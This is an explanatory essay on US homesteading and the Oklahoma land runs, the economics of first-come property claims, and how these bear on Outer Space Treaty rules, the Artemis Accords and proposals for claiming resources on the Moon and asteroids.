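# Land rushes and homesteading as precedents for first-come claims on space resources

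## How did the Homestead Act and the Oklahoma land runs give out land?

The Homestead Act of 1862 and the Oklahoma land runs of 1889 to 1895 gave United States public land to settlers, largely to whoever came first. Writers on space settlement cite this history as both a model and a warning. The Space Review's *US public land policy and applications for the Moon and Mars* treats federal land policy as a success that could work again on the Moon, but with auctions instead of free claims. Pacific Standard's *The Moon May Soon Face an American Frontier-Era Land Rush* warns of "Lunar Sooners" who would take the best sites around an early base.

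The argument relies on first possession, the rule that an unowned or open thing belongs to whoever takes it first. In space, that rule conflicts with the non-appropriation rule in Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bars nations from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies. Some researchers on advanced AI also fear lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a distribution of resources or power, becomes very hard to reverse.

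### A claim under the 1862 Act

Any head of a family, and anyone aged twenty-one or over, could claim land under the Act if they had never borne arms against the United States and were a citizen or had declared their intention to become one. The Oklahoma Historical Society's *The Opening of Oklahoma* explains that single and widowed women could file in their own names, but wives generally could not.

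A claimant first chose a vacant tract of public land of up to 160 acres (a quarter section, or a square half a mile on each side). The claimant then made an "entry" at the district land office, swearing that the land was for their own use, for actual settlement and cultivation, and paid a ten-dollar fee and small commissions. The entry kept rivals off the tract but did not give the claimant title. To get title, the settler had to live on the land and farm it for five years, and anyone who abandoned it for more than six months could lose it.

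After the five years, and within two more, the settler "proved up" by bringing two credible witnesses to swear that the conditions had been met. The government then issued a patent, the deed of ownership. Settlers could skip the wait through "commutation," which meant proving they had already settled and cultivated the land and paying the government's minimum price, usually $1.25 an acre or $200 for a full claim. Coming first therefore gave a settler only the chance to earn the land, though one with cash could get it sooner.

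According to the National Archives, the Homestead Act had distributed 270 million acres by the time the scheme ended in 1986, with a last claim in Alaska. In *Homesteading by the Numbers*, a National Park Service tally, Arrington (2007) counts about four million claims and puts the total area at 10% of all US land, spread over thirty states. Homesteading peaked in 1913, half a century after the Act took effect.

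The success rate is less certain. Arrington says that more than half of homesteaders proved up, while National Parks Traveler's *By the Numbers* (2011) says that 1.6 million people received title, which is 40% of four million claims. The rates may differ because the first counts people and the second counts claims, and some people filed more than once. The 1.6 million figure fits the acreage, since 270 million acres divided among that many owners is about 169 acres each, close to the standard 160-acre claim.

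### How the Oklahoma land became open

Homesteaders could claim only public land, and central Oklahoma was not open to them before 1889. From 1820 onward, the federal government had forced Native nations of the Southeast, including the Creek, Seminole and Cherokee, to move to what it called Indian Territory. In an 1866 treaty, the Creek Nation ceded the western half of its land there for 30 cents an acre. Under the treaty, the ceded land was to provide homes for other Native peoples and for former slaves.

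The government settled other tribes on parts of the cession but left a large tract in the middle empty, which people came to call the Unassigned Lands or the Oklahoma country. White campaigners known as boomers demanded that tract for homesteads and tried several times to occupy it, beginning in 1879, according to the National Cowboy Museum. Troops removed them.

In his *Special Message* of February 1889, President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the government had to buy out the Creeks before it could open the land. The United States had long read the 1866 treaty as limiting what it could do with the land the Creeks had ceded, and the Creeks held "more than the ordinary Indian title" because they had a patent from the government. The two sides agreed on $1.25 an acre for the Oklahoma country, less the 30 cents already paid, which left 95 cents an acre on about 1.39 million acres. The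 government would also pay 75 cents an acre for about 1.28 million acres of other land, which it had partly turned over to Native use, bringing the total to $2,280,857.10. Creek delegates had opened the talks, and Cleveland thought the agreement free of "any suspicion of unfairness or injustice".

Congress then appropriated about $1.9 million to buy out the Seminoles. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that year that the money was conditional on their releasing every claim to the land they had ceded in 1866. Both sums came from the Treasury, and the settlers who followed paid only their fees.

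The Cherokees held out longer. They collected rent from cattlemen on the Cherokee Outlet, a strip along the northern edge of the Oklahoma country. The historian Berlin Chapman (1962) records that they rejected terms like those the Creeks had accepted. In 1890 President Benjamin Harrison ordered the herds off the Outlet, which cut off the rent. In December 1891 the Cherokees signed an agreement to sell the Outlet for about $8.6 million.

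Seventy years later the Indian Claims Commission, a federal tribunal for old tribal grievances, called the price of $1.30 an acre "unconscionable" and valued the land at $3.75. It awarded the Cherokees $14,789,476.15, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1962). The Bureau put the tract at eight million acres, but the award matches the six million in Chapman's account. Each eligible Cherokee had received about $265.70 from the original sale, according to Visit Cherokee Nation's *The Cost of Free Land*. The Bureau expected each person on a tribal roll closed in 1907, or that person's heirs, to receive somewhat less than $280 from the award after fees and deductions.

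Elsewhere, the government usually opened land through allotment. It assigned each member of a tribe a farm, commonly of 160 acres, then bought the "surplus" and opened it to settlers. Native owners often lost the allotted farms too. Congress had at first placed them in trust for twenty-five years, but a series of laws weakened that protection, and speculators paid clerks for early access to the allotment records. The Oklahoma Historical Society estimates that more than 90 million acres, about two-thirds of all Native-held land, passed to non-Native owners.

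### The run of 22 April 1889

On 23 March 1889 Harrison, in *Proclamation 288*, declared that the Oklahoma country would open at noon on 22 April "and not before". This was a land run, in which the first person to reach and stake a plot after a fixed hour could claim it. Anyone who entered and occupied the land before that hour would permanently lose all right to it. Homestead law still applied, with changes. Nobody could claim more than one quarter section. Congress reserved two sections in each township for schools and suspended the early-purchase option so that settlers could not claim land and quickly sell it. Anyone who had tried and failed to get title to a homestead elsewhere could try again here.

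About 50,000 people took part, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Some had crossed the Cherokee Outlet under army escort to reach the northern line. Others waited near Fort Reno for a cannon shot, and others came by train on a railway that already ran through the middle of the district.

The tract measured 1,887,796 acres, which left room for roughly 11,100 farms of 160 acres each after the school sections were taken out. *What Was the Oklahoma Land Rush* reports that settlers had staked more than 11,000 claims by nightfall, so nearly all the farmland was claimed in an afternoon and most of the runners got none of it. Lew Carroll, a Kansas farmer, searched with his family for two days and went home after finding nothing that suited them, but he staked a claim in the run of 1893.

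Many of the others had come for town lots. Guthrie, a railway stop that morning, held about ten thousand people two days later, and Oklahoma City grew the same way around another station. Much of the crowd soon moved on, and the 1890 census recorded 5,333 people in Guthrie and 4,151 in Oklahoma City.

### Sooners and the settling of disputes

A Sooner was someone who entered the Oklahoma land before the lawful starting time. Some hid in the brush, but others had permission to be there, which made their cases more awkward. *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma* (Chapman, 1957) traces these "legal sooners" through the National Archives. They were deputy marshals, land officials, railway workers and army teamsters who used their presence to start a claim before anyone from the border could arrive.

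Two federal inspectors reported about 300 people in and around Guthrie before noon, and one of them watched men finish surveying the town before eleven o'clock. The land office, which had asked for deputies to protect it, opened at noon. The first man through the door, Mark Cohn, was a Sooner. He swore in an affidavit that he was not one, then filed claims for two special deputies on land that became East Guthrie.

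The law was poorly drafted for such cases. Congress had barred people who "enter upon and occupy" the land, and it was unclear whether that covered a railwayman who lived beside the track. The meaning of "noon" was also unclear. Railway clocks at Guthrie showed twelve about half an hour before solar noon, which Chapman takes to be the correct meaning. For the next big run, in 1892, Harrison specified central standard time.

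Farm disputes went to the district land office, with appeals to the General Land Office and the Secretary of the Interior. Town lot disputes at first had no tribunal. Settlers in Guthrie set up a board of arbitration, which gave each lot to its first occupant without asking whether that person had entered illegally. One member defended this by saying that it was up to the federal government to judge illegal entry.

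Disputes over who owned a lot could last for years. William Jones, the US marshal for Kansas, had been in Guthrie before the opening and occupied a lot near the land office at about half past two on the day of the opening. The town authorities awarded him a certificate for the lot in May 1889, and the government removed him from office six days later. In 1891 a federal townsite board refused him the deed. The dispute was still before the Interior Department when he died in 1895, and the lot eventually went to the city.

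In 1893 the Supreme Court interpreted the wording and ruled against a railway worker. Justice David Brewer's opinion held that no one who was inside the district at noon could take a homestead there, even if they had a lawful reason to be inside. By then the land office had recorded roughly 5,000 contested claims, according to Pacific Standard. The government usually cancelled the claims of the legal sooners, but some had already used the land for years or sold it.

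### From race to lottery to auction

Officials kept holding land runs for six more years and tried to correct their problems. They opened lands of the Iowa, Sac and Fox, Pottawatomie and Shawnee in September 1891 and 4.3 million acres of Cheyenne and Arapaho land in April 1892. The largest run, into the Cherokee Outlet on 16 September 1893, drew as many as 100,000 people. The last, in May 1895, gave out former Kickapoo land within a tract of only 183,000 acres.

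To keep Sooners out of the Cherokee Outlet, the government required every runner to register beforehand at a booth on the border. One supervisor expected no more than 50,000 registrations, but *Opening of the Cherokee Outlet* (Chapman, 1962) estimates that clerks issued about 115,000 certificates. The land would make fewer than 40,000 farms, many of them too dry to work. *Building a Life* (Brown, 1993) describes queues more than a mile long in drought and extreme heat, with water selling for five to ten cents a cup and reports of elderly people dying in line.

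The Interior Department also tried to make the race fairer. It limited trains to fifteen miles an hour and made them stop at least every five miles, so that passengers would not easily beat riders on horseback. These measures did not keep the Sooners out. One lieutenant had forty cavalrymen to watch seventy miles of border, and an official in charge of the arrangements doubted that the entire US cavalry could have stopped them all.

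Certificates also did not settle who had reached a plot first. In the better eastern third of the Outlet, several people often claimed the same quarter section. Claimants ploughed a few furrows or started a well to show possession, and some agreed with their nearest neighbour to act as each other's witnesses.

By 1901, when the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita lands were due to be opened, few people in Washington still defended the land run. Kevin Cook's account on HistoryNet quotes officials' objections. Ethan Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, complained of "utter disregard of law and order" and contested claims at the earlier openings. Representative John Lacey of Iowa said that five or six men often claimed the same quarter section, that bloodshed often followed, and that it took an army to protect settlers during the race. Trespassers were already entering the lands, and the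 cavalry at Fort Sill could not control them. RallyPoint's *Kiowa-Comanche-Apache Opening* repeats one official's estimate that there were perhaps 50,000.

So the government drew lots. People registered over about two weeks in July and received a permit to inspect the land. Clerks sealed some 164,000 names in envelopes and tumbled them in two large boxes, and boys too young to have registered pulled them out. People chose from about 13,000 farms in the order their names were drawn. Officials expected the first choice in the Lawton district, beside the future town, to be worth $20,000 to $40,000. Speed no longer decided who got the land, and Hitchcock praised the "151,000 disappointed applicants" for going home quietly. Winners still had to make entry and prove up. At least one, a homesteader from Kansas, came back with the family to find a claim jumper on the land and had to go to court.

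The government auctioned the town lots in 1901. In December 1906 it sold farmland too, taking sealed bids for about 500,000 acres in the south-west, most of it pasture held back from the lottery. The highest bidders won, and they could pay in instalments as long as they lived on the land.

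## What did giving land to the first comer achieve, and what did it cost?

By 1906 the US government had distributed land by free claim, race, lottery and auction. Economists still disagree about whether the free claims were a mistake. Defenders argue that free claims suited a government with few officials and settlers with little money. Critics argue that people can spend as much money and effort competing for free land as the land is worth.

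### The case for first possession

An auction seems the obvious alternative, since it sells the land to whoever will pay most and the public gets the money. But Lueck and Miceli (2004) point out in *Property Law* that auctions have costs too. The government has to survey the land, choose the size of the plots, run the sale and keep trespassers off. Under first possession, claimants bear most of the cost of taking and holding the land. The government still surveyed the land and staffed the land offices under the Homestead Act, so it saved less than this suggests.

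In *Homesteading the Plains* (2017), the historians Richard Edwards, Jacob Friefeld and Rebecca Wingo argue that settlers deterred fraud by watching each other's claims. Far Outliers' *Missouri River Travelogue* reproduces the passage, in which they also criticise earlier scholars for looking mainly at the overworked land office clerks.

The Act also helped people with little capital, though less than "free land" implies. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz, 2021) puts the total fees at $18, against $200 to buy the same 160 acres. The $182 saved was more than half a year's wages for a labourer. But a settler also needed between $600 and $1,600 for the journey, tools, livestock, a house and food until the first good harvest. Free land therefore cut the cost of starting a farm by between 11% and 30%.

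Another argument is that the rule rewards use. The philosopher John Locke held that people come to own unowned land by mixing their labour with it, and the Act put a similar idea into law by requiring five years of farming. The argument works only if the land has no owner. The encyclopedia entry *Original Assignment of Private Property* notes that, in America, this reasoning assumed colonists could homestead freely because Native peoples supposedly still lived in a state of nature.

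The economist Douglas Allen defends homesteading as a way to secure territory. In *Homesteading and Property Rights; Or, "How the West Was Really Won"* (1991), he argued that because buyers will pay little for land the government cannot protect, many countries gave frontier land away instead of auctioning it. Allen and Leonard develop the idea in *Why the Rush?*, arguing that homesteading rushed millions of people into particular areas, where their presence gave the United States real control without military force.

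This may explain the early decades better than the later ones, because homesteading peaked in 1913, when no rival power was contesting the American West. "Without military force" is also too generous a description of the whole process, since the government had already forced Native nations off much of the land and used cavalry to control the openings in Oklahoma.

### How a race can waste the prize

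In economics, a resource's rent is its value minus the costs of using it. Rent dissipation is the loss of that value through rivals' spending or rushing in early to claim the resource first. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) applied this idea to homesteading and criticised the policy for causing wasteful races.

A frontier plot may be too remote to be worth farming yet but become valuable as towns and railways get closer. A settler who was sure of getting it would wait. If the plot goes to the first comer, waiting means losing it, so each rival tries to arrive a little before the others. They arrive earlier and earlier until the winner's losses from years of farming too soon equal the plot's whole value, leaving no overall gain.

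Lueck and Miceli give a formula for this. Let R be what the plot yields per year at the start, g the rate at which the yield grows, r the interest rate (which has to be higher than g), and C the one-off cost of settling. The present value of settling in year t is:

V(t) = R/(r − g) × e^(−(r − g)t) − C × e^(−rt)

The first term is the value today of all harvests from year t onward, and the second is that of the settling cost. A lone claimant does best by settling at t* = ln(rC/R)/g, when the yield has grown to equal the interest on the settling cost. Equal rivals settle at t = ln((r − g)C/R)/g, which is always earlier than t* and makes V zero.

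Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot's annual yield starts at 1 and grows by 3% a year, the interest rate is 5%, and settling costs 100. Waiting a year saves 5 in interest, so a lone claimant should wait until the plot yields 5 a year, which happens in year 54. Settling then is worth about 10 in present value, after costs. With equal rivals, settlement comes in year 23, when the plot yields only 2 a year. Its future harvests are then worth 100, just enough to cover the cost of settling.

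The result changes if one claimant has lower costs than everyone else:

| Situation | Claimant's cost | Settles | Present value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 100 | Year 54 | About 10 |
| Equal rivals | 100 | Year 23 | 0 |
| Rivals' cost is 100 | 80 | Just before year 23 | About 6 |
| Rivals' cost is 100 | 20 | At once | 30 |

The claimant with a cost of 80 would prefer to wait until year 46, when settling would be worth about 12, but it must settle earlier to beat its rivals and so loses about half of that value. The claimant with a cost of 20 loses nothing by racing, because it would settle at once even without rivals. In this example, anyone whose cost is 40 or less can settle on their own best date and still be first. Racing therefore wastes the value of the claim when rivals are equal, but a claimant with far lower costs than its rivals keeps that value. A country with a large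 lead in AI might have this advantage in space.

The model's outcome depends on what rivals know and can do. If everyone knows everyone else's costs, only the claimant with the lowest costs has a reason to enter, so there is no race. If rivals can spend money to bring their costs down to the leader's, the waste returns, but it comes from spending on preparation rather than from settling too early. Lueck and Miceli expect most cost advantages to shrink as others copy them, but think that differences in talent and luck will usually leave the winner with some gain.

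The effects of a first-come rule also depend on what the first comer gets to own. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, distinguishes owning a whole stock from owning only what one takes from it. If the first person to claim a bison herd owned the herd, people would race to claim it, which could be wasteful, but the winner would have a reason to look after it. Because the herd was too hard to guard, hunters owned only the animals they killed. Each had a reason to kill quickly before others did, which risked ruining the herd.

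### How much was wasted in Oklahoma?

The Oklahoma runs do not fit the simple model exactly, because nobody could lawfully settle before the starting hour, so rivals competed on speed instead. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims, from five runs and one lottery, to test whether they raced as the theory predicts. People raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, so the effort of reaching good land offset some of its extra value.

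Bohanon and Coelho (1998) also compared the runs with the lottery and concluded that participants lost "some, if not all" of the benefit of the free land, which is a wide range. A lottery removes the reward for speed, but people can still spend time and money competing and get no land, as most of those who registered in 1901 did.

More runners per farm meant more wasted journeys. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings? (2020)* compares land grant records with census data and finds that historical accounts greatly overstate how many people rushed. The familiar figure of 50,000 for 1889 may therefore be too high, and so may estimates of waste that rely on it.

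Economists disagree about whether the races for land outside Oklahoma wasted much. Lueck and Miceli list Anderson and Hill among the critics of homesteading, and Allen among those who think the losses from racing were minimal. Mattheis and Raz cite a 1995 study in which most economic historians did not think the Homestead Act had harmed productivity.

### Failure and fraud

A group of earlier historians thought the Act had failed even on its own terms. Cleveland Review of Books' *Revisiting an Origin Story* (2019) summarises their view that most farmers bought their land, too few homesteaders gained title to their claims, and the process was deeply corrupt. Edwards, Friefeld and Wingo re-examined the records and reached a more favourable view on each point.

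Far Outliers' *Better Statistics on Homesteading* (2023) reproduces a calculation that farmland in seventeen western states grew by about 231 million acres between 1860 and 1900, and that homesteaders had claimed about 76 million acres, or 33.1% of the increase. The historian Fred Shannon had estimated that less than a sixth of new farms began as homesteads. The 33.1% figure is probably a little high because it includes claims that settlers had not yet proved up, some of which would have failed. Even at that figure, most new farmland in the West did not come from homesteading.

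Prairie Public (2024) reports Edwards's finding that a majority of claimants gained title to their land and created "a stable middle-class society of small property owners". The lower estimate, that 40% of claims succeeded, implies that about 2.4 million claims ended without a homestead title. Settlers whose claims failed could lose whatever they had put into the land. Some of that loss is the kind of waste Anderson and Hill had in mind, but drought and bad luck also ruined farms, so we can't use the failure rate to measure how much racing wasted.

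Three historians examined late nineteenth-century homestead claims in ten townships of Dawes and Custer counties, Nebraska, and estimated much less fraud than older accounts suggest. According to a passage in Far Outliers' *Calculating Homestead Fraud Rates* (2023), at most 8.5% of the homesteads that settlers proved up there may have involved fraud, and the true rate was plausibly about half that. This is good evidence against the idea that most homesteads were fraudulent, but ten townships are too few to give a national rate.

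### What happened once the land could be sold?

If owners can sell, a bad first allocation might not matter for long. The Coase theorem holds that when ownership is clear and bargaining takes no time or money, a resource will end up in its most valuable use whoever gets it first. Real bargaining takes both, so the question is how long a bad first allocation lasts.

In the first third of the nineteenth century, Georgia gave out more than two-thirds of its territory in eight lotteries. Surveyors first divided each area into equal plots, which ranged from 40 to 490 acres depending on the area. Winners did not have to live on the land and could sell it immediately. Bleakley and Ferrie's *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (2012) compares farm sizes in the lottery areas with those in nearby counties that had given out land in other ways.

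The plots changed hands quickly. Bleakley and Ferrie cite tax records from four counties in which only 12% of landowners had won the plot they occupied. But the original plot sizes continued to affect farm sizes for much longer. As late as 1880, an extra acre in the original plot still meant about one extra acre in the average farm. The effect had fallen by half by 1900 and took about 150 years to disappear. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the poorly sized farms lowered land values by about 20% in the late nineteenth century.

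Part of the reason is that a farmer can usually expand only onto a neighbour's land. Suppose two adjoining farms are each ten acres too small, and the loss from being the wrong size grows with the square of the shortfall. If one farmer buys ten acres from the other, the buyer's loss disappears, but the seller is now twenty acres short and has four times the loss. That increase is three times the buyer's gain, so no price would be acceptable to both. Merging whole farms can solve this, but then any one owner can hold out for a better price.

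Mattheis and Raz studied whether the terms of the Homestead Act had lasting effects. Between 1865 and 1870, the Osage Nation ceded land in southern Kansas on the condition that the government sell it. Settlers there paid $1.25 an acre and got title at once, while settlers outside the ceded land could homestead. Plots were the same size on both sides of the boundary, which ran in straight lines and followed no natural feature.

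In 1990, typical house values just outside the boundary, on the homesteading side, were about half a standard deviation lower than just inside (a standard deviation measures how widely values vary). In 2000, income per person was about 0.85 standard deviations lower. Farther east, where settlers had bought most of the land on both sides before the Act, there was no such gap. Wichita, which developed inside the boundary, accounts for some of the difference, but the gap in house values remains when the city and its surroundings are excluded.

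In a second test, Mattheis and Raz studied Midwestern counties that were partly settled when the Act passed in 1862. Counties farther from the country's centre of population had more land left for homesteaders, and the pair used that distance to isolate the Act's effect. They found that each extra ten percentage points of homesteaded land lowered a county's later income per person by about 0.13 standard deviations.

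They think the five-year farming requirement attracted and kept people who were especially good at farming, which later slowed the growth of towns and industry. The timing partly supports this. In 1880, more people worked in farming on the homesteading side. The difference had faded by 1900 but grew again after 1910 as the region industrialised. A temporary condition on ownership may therefore have had effects long after it ended.

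These results measure the effect of the conditions attached to free land more than the effect of first possession. Land inside the boundary was sold at a fixed price, which also favours whoever arrives first, so the comparison does not test auctions. Mattheis and Raz warn that they cannot say whether the Act made the country as a whole poorer, since some of the people and businesses missing from homesteaded areas may have gone elsewhere.

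Allen and Leonard (2021), in *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence*, reached a similar result with different data. They matched individual land titles to satellite images and compared land homesteaded between 1862 and 1940 with land sold for cash in those years. The homesteaded land is less developed today, although its owners have had the same legal rights as cash buyers since they got title. Allen and Leonard suggest that early homesteaders were "in the way" of later development. They also found that differences between the settlers could not explain the gap, which is hard to reconcile with Mattheis and Raz's explanation. Both studies found that homesteading did lasting harm, but they explain it differently.

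Giving land to a few large owners also had lasting costs. The government granted railway companies alternate square miles along their routes, in a chessboard pattern, and ownership of that land became more concentrated. *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States* estimates that this concentration lowers land values today by 4.5% and the value of buildings and other fixed capital by 23%. The effects are now between 23% and 64% of their historical size, so 150 years of sales have undone only part of the original pattern.

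The effects of a first allocation can fade much faster when the main obstacle is legal. In Palm Springs, California, the government had divided land in the same chessboard pattern between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Native owner. Restrictions on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribe's land kept most housing off it. After the government relaxed those restrictions in 1959, the number of homes and the value of property on the tribe's land caught up with those on the neighbouring squares, according to Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*.

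The Coase theorem explains how sales can move land to better uses, but Lueck and Miceli note that the first allocation still decides who becomes richer. A lottery winner in Georgia who sold a plot the next day kept the money, and no later sale compensated the Creeks and Cherokees whom the government had evicted from the land.

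## May the first to reach the Moon or an asteroid keep what it takes?

A homesteader who met the conditions came to own the land. Under the usual reading of space law, nobody can own ground on the Moon, even by arriving first. A first arrival keeps its own equipment and, in the view of the United States and a growing number of other countries, any material it removes.

### What the Outer Space Treaty provides

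The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds more than a hundred countries, including all the major space powers. Under Article I, the exploration and use of space are "the province of all mankind" and must be for the benefit of all countries, and every state has free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by ...".

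Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies and citizens do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. Article IX requires states to act with due regard for each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that might seriously interfere with another state's activities.

Under Article VIII, objects landed or built on a celestial body keep the same owner, so a first arrival keeps its base and machines. However, Article XII requires states to let each other's representatives visit their stations on the Moon, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice.

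### Does the ban bind private owners?

Dennis Hope has made millions of dollars selling plots on the Moon. He says that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty binds states but not individuals. *Non-Appropriation, No Problem* (Wrench, 2019) rejects this reading, but it has more serious defenders than Hope.

Supporters of private ownership draw their best argument from the 1979 Moon Agreement, which expressly bans any organisation or person from owning lunar ground. *The Space Homestead Act*, a draft bill from the Space Settlement Institute, argues that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had not already banned such ownership, since the new rule would otherwise have been unnecessary. The bill adds that US courts already uphold an American's ownership of land in another country without claiming that country for the United States.

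Wrench replies that the treaty makes governments liable for damage their companies cause, so it would be paradoxical to let those companies freely break their governments' promises. The comparison to foreign land also has a problem. An American's title to a house in France comes from French law, and French courts and police protect it. No state can grant or protect title to a plot on the Moon without exercising the kind of power that Article II denies it.

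The case for binding private owners is therefore the stronger one. The inference from the Moon Agreement is weak because treaties often repeat an existing rule to remove doubt about it.

The economist Alexander Salter (2026) takes the other side in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, arguing that a purely private settlement fits Article II better than a government one because a privately owned community does not extend anyone's sovereignty. He acknowledges that the state must supervise the settlement under Article VI, but says "supervision is not jurisdiction". That is true of Article VI, but Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over the spacecraft and bases on its registry and the people in them. A private settlement would therefore still come under some state's law, though that law could not give it ownership of the ground.

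### Does the ban cover material as well as ground?

Even if nobody can own the ground, a miner might own what comes out of it. Article I allows states to use space, and it is hard to use water or metal without taking it. Wrench therefore reads Article II as a narrow ban on claims of sovereignty, which leaves room for some ownership of extracted resources. Past practice gives this reading some support. The United States has treated the 382 kilograms of rock from the Apollo missions as its own for over fifty years, but it collected the rock for science, which Article I protects separately.

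Opponents point out that Article II bars states from appropriating space by "use". Wrench cites the space lawyer Ram Jakhu, who recalls that Belgian and French delegates told a UN committee that the treaty ruled out property rights as well as sovereignty. Small asteroids pose a further difficulty, because a miner who processes an entire asteroid has taken the celestial body itself, whereas removing a few tonnes of lunar soil leaves the Moon much as it was.

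Wrench answers with three regimes in which, he argues, people can own resources without anyone owning the place they came from:

- **The deep seabed.** No state may claim it, but miners can own the minerals they raise. For most countries, this works through an international authority that licenses the mining, which space does not have.
- **Antarctica.** A treaty puts territorial claims on hold while allowing countries to fish the surrounding seas. It is a poor guide to mining, which a 1991 protocol bans there.
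- **Water in the American West.** Under the doctrine of prior appropriation, the first person to divert water and put it to use may go on taking that amount each year, ahead of later users, without owning the river.

The water rule is a form of first possession that covers the first user's future use as well as the water already taken. Applied to lunar ice, it would let the first miner keep taking ice from a deposit ahead of everyone else.

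The treaty's wording does not settle the dispute. According to Wrench, the space lawyer Michael Listner described academics in 2015 as split "right down the middle". Since then, national laws and agreements have moved towards letting miners keep what they extract.

The Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and bars anyone from owning "natural resources in place". The words "in place" leave some room to own material once it is removed, but the parties also agreed to set up an international regime for mining and to share the benefits fairly.

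Fewer than twenty countries have joined the agreement, and Wrench found no spacefaring nation among them. The historian Rainer Zitelmann, writing in Reason in June 2026, imagines some of these countries suing an asteroid miner for a share of the profits. He concludes that they would probably lose because so few countries have joined.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

In 2015 the US Congress passed a law entitling American citizens to resources they obtain from asteroids or elsewhere in space, provided they obtain them under applicable law, including the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body. Luxembourg followed in 2017, providing in the first article of its law that space resources can be appropriated. It planned to invest at least $230 million to attract companies.

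These laws protect a company only once it has the material. Finding a deposit or landing beside it gives no right to keep others away. Like Lueck's bison hunters, miners who can reach the same ice each have a reason to take it first.

A legal right to mined material has not been enough to start an industry. Planetary Resources, an American company that had lobbied for the 2015 law, welcomed Luxembourg's law as a step towards "stability and predictability". Luxembourg also agreed to co-fund a prospecting spacecraft by Deep Space Industries, which also hoped to mine asteroids. Other firms bought both companies within two years of the Luxembourg law, before either had mined an asteroid.

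The Artemis Accords extend the American reading to other governments. The United States and seven partners signed these non-binding principles for civil space exploration in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation under Article II. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

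The Accords also provide for safety zones. An operator announces an area where its work, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference, and other signatories agree to notify the operator and coordinate with it before working there. The operator should base the zone's size on scientific and engineering principles, change it as the work changes, and end it when the work ends. Signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas. Formally, a safety zone implements the duty to consult under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty and gives no right to exclude anyone.

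In practice, a safety zone could come close to giving an operator control of a site for as long as its work there continues. The best places at the lunar south pole combine long periods of sunlight with nearby ice, and there are few of them. A rocket landing on the Moon throws dust at high speed over long distances, so an operator could give real engineering reasons for keeping others well back.

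NASA plans to spend roughly $20 billion over seven years on a south polar base, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, has said that "this time the goal is to stay". A permanent base could justify a permanent zone without the operator ever having to claim the ground.

Other countries could still request consultations under Article IX, ask to visit under Article XII, or reject a zone that was larger than safety required. A state outside the Accords, such as China, has not promised to respect the zones, though it still owes other states due regard under the treaty. But no court automatically hears such disputes, and a country that arrived later and disputed a zone would have to decide whether to land there anyway.

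### The law in late 2026

The main attempt to agree on common rules is in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which works by consensus. One of its working groups has been refining recommended principles on space resources since March 2025. The group published a consolidated draft by its chair, Steven Freeland, alongside a meeting on 24 September 2026, the first of six planned before the committee's legal subcommittee meets in April 2027.

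The principles will not be binding, and member states can still change them. But Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks they may become the foundations of international law on space resources. The new draft selects, combines or drops alternatives from earlier versions, so governments now have a single text to negotiate over. Because decisions are made by consensus, any member can block the text, including those that oppose the American reading.

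US statements that autumn were inconsistent. On 6 September President Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network, that the Moon belonged to the United States, according to *Трамп "присвоил" Луну* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Open Magazine's *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’* (2026) gives the wording as "THE MOON IS OURS". Article II of the Outer Space Treaty rules out such a claim, and the post did not change US law.

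Trump's formal proclamation of 3 November, *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (The White House, 2026), did not repeat the claim. It declares space "the province of all humans" and open to exploration, use and "a permanent presence by American citizens", consistent with US law and the country's international obligations. Cowing (2026) reprints the text in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* and asks what it adds to treaties that have covered the same subjects for decades.

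The proclamation adds very little in law. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*, notes that it contains no direction or funding. Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told her that its wording fits the Outer Space Treaty but does not make space a "global commons" in the legal sense. Several administrations have taken this position, and it matters for mining because users of a commons might expect a say in who takes what.

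### Proposals for homesteading in space

Some advocates want settlers to own the ground as well as the resources they extract. Under the draft Space Homestead Act, US courts would recognise the land claim of any private company that established a permanently inhabited settlement, with regular transport open to any paying passenger. The company could sell or mine the land, but would lose recognition of its claim if it deliberately abandoned the settlement.

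This resembles proving up under the Homestead Act, since settlers must occupy land before they get title to it, but the claims are much larger. The first settlement on the Moon could claim up to 600,000 square miles, about 4% of the surface and over 40% more land than the Homestead Act ever gave out. On Mars the limit would be 3.6 million square miles, roughly the size of the United States. A settlement could claim an entire asteroid if its surface was under a million square miles, which is true of every asteroid except Ceres. A lunar company would need to occupy only a base somewhere inside its claim, whereas a homesteader had to farm the land.

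The bill limits how much the first settler can take. No company could control two claims on the same body, and each new claim there would be at least 15% smaller than the one before. Even an endless series of lunar claims would therefore total no more than 4 million square miles, or about 27% of the Moon. The second settler would get up to 510,000 square miles, so being first would matter more for the choice of site than for the amount of land.

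Rand Simberg argues in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* (2012) that companies struggle to raise money for space ventures because they cannot get clear title to land there. A US law recognising their claims would let them sell the land or borrow against it. It would also undermine the Moon Agreement, which Simberg counts as a benefit.

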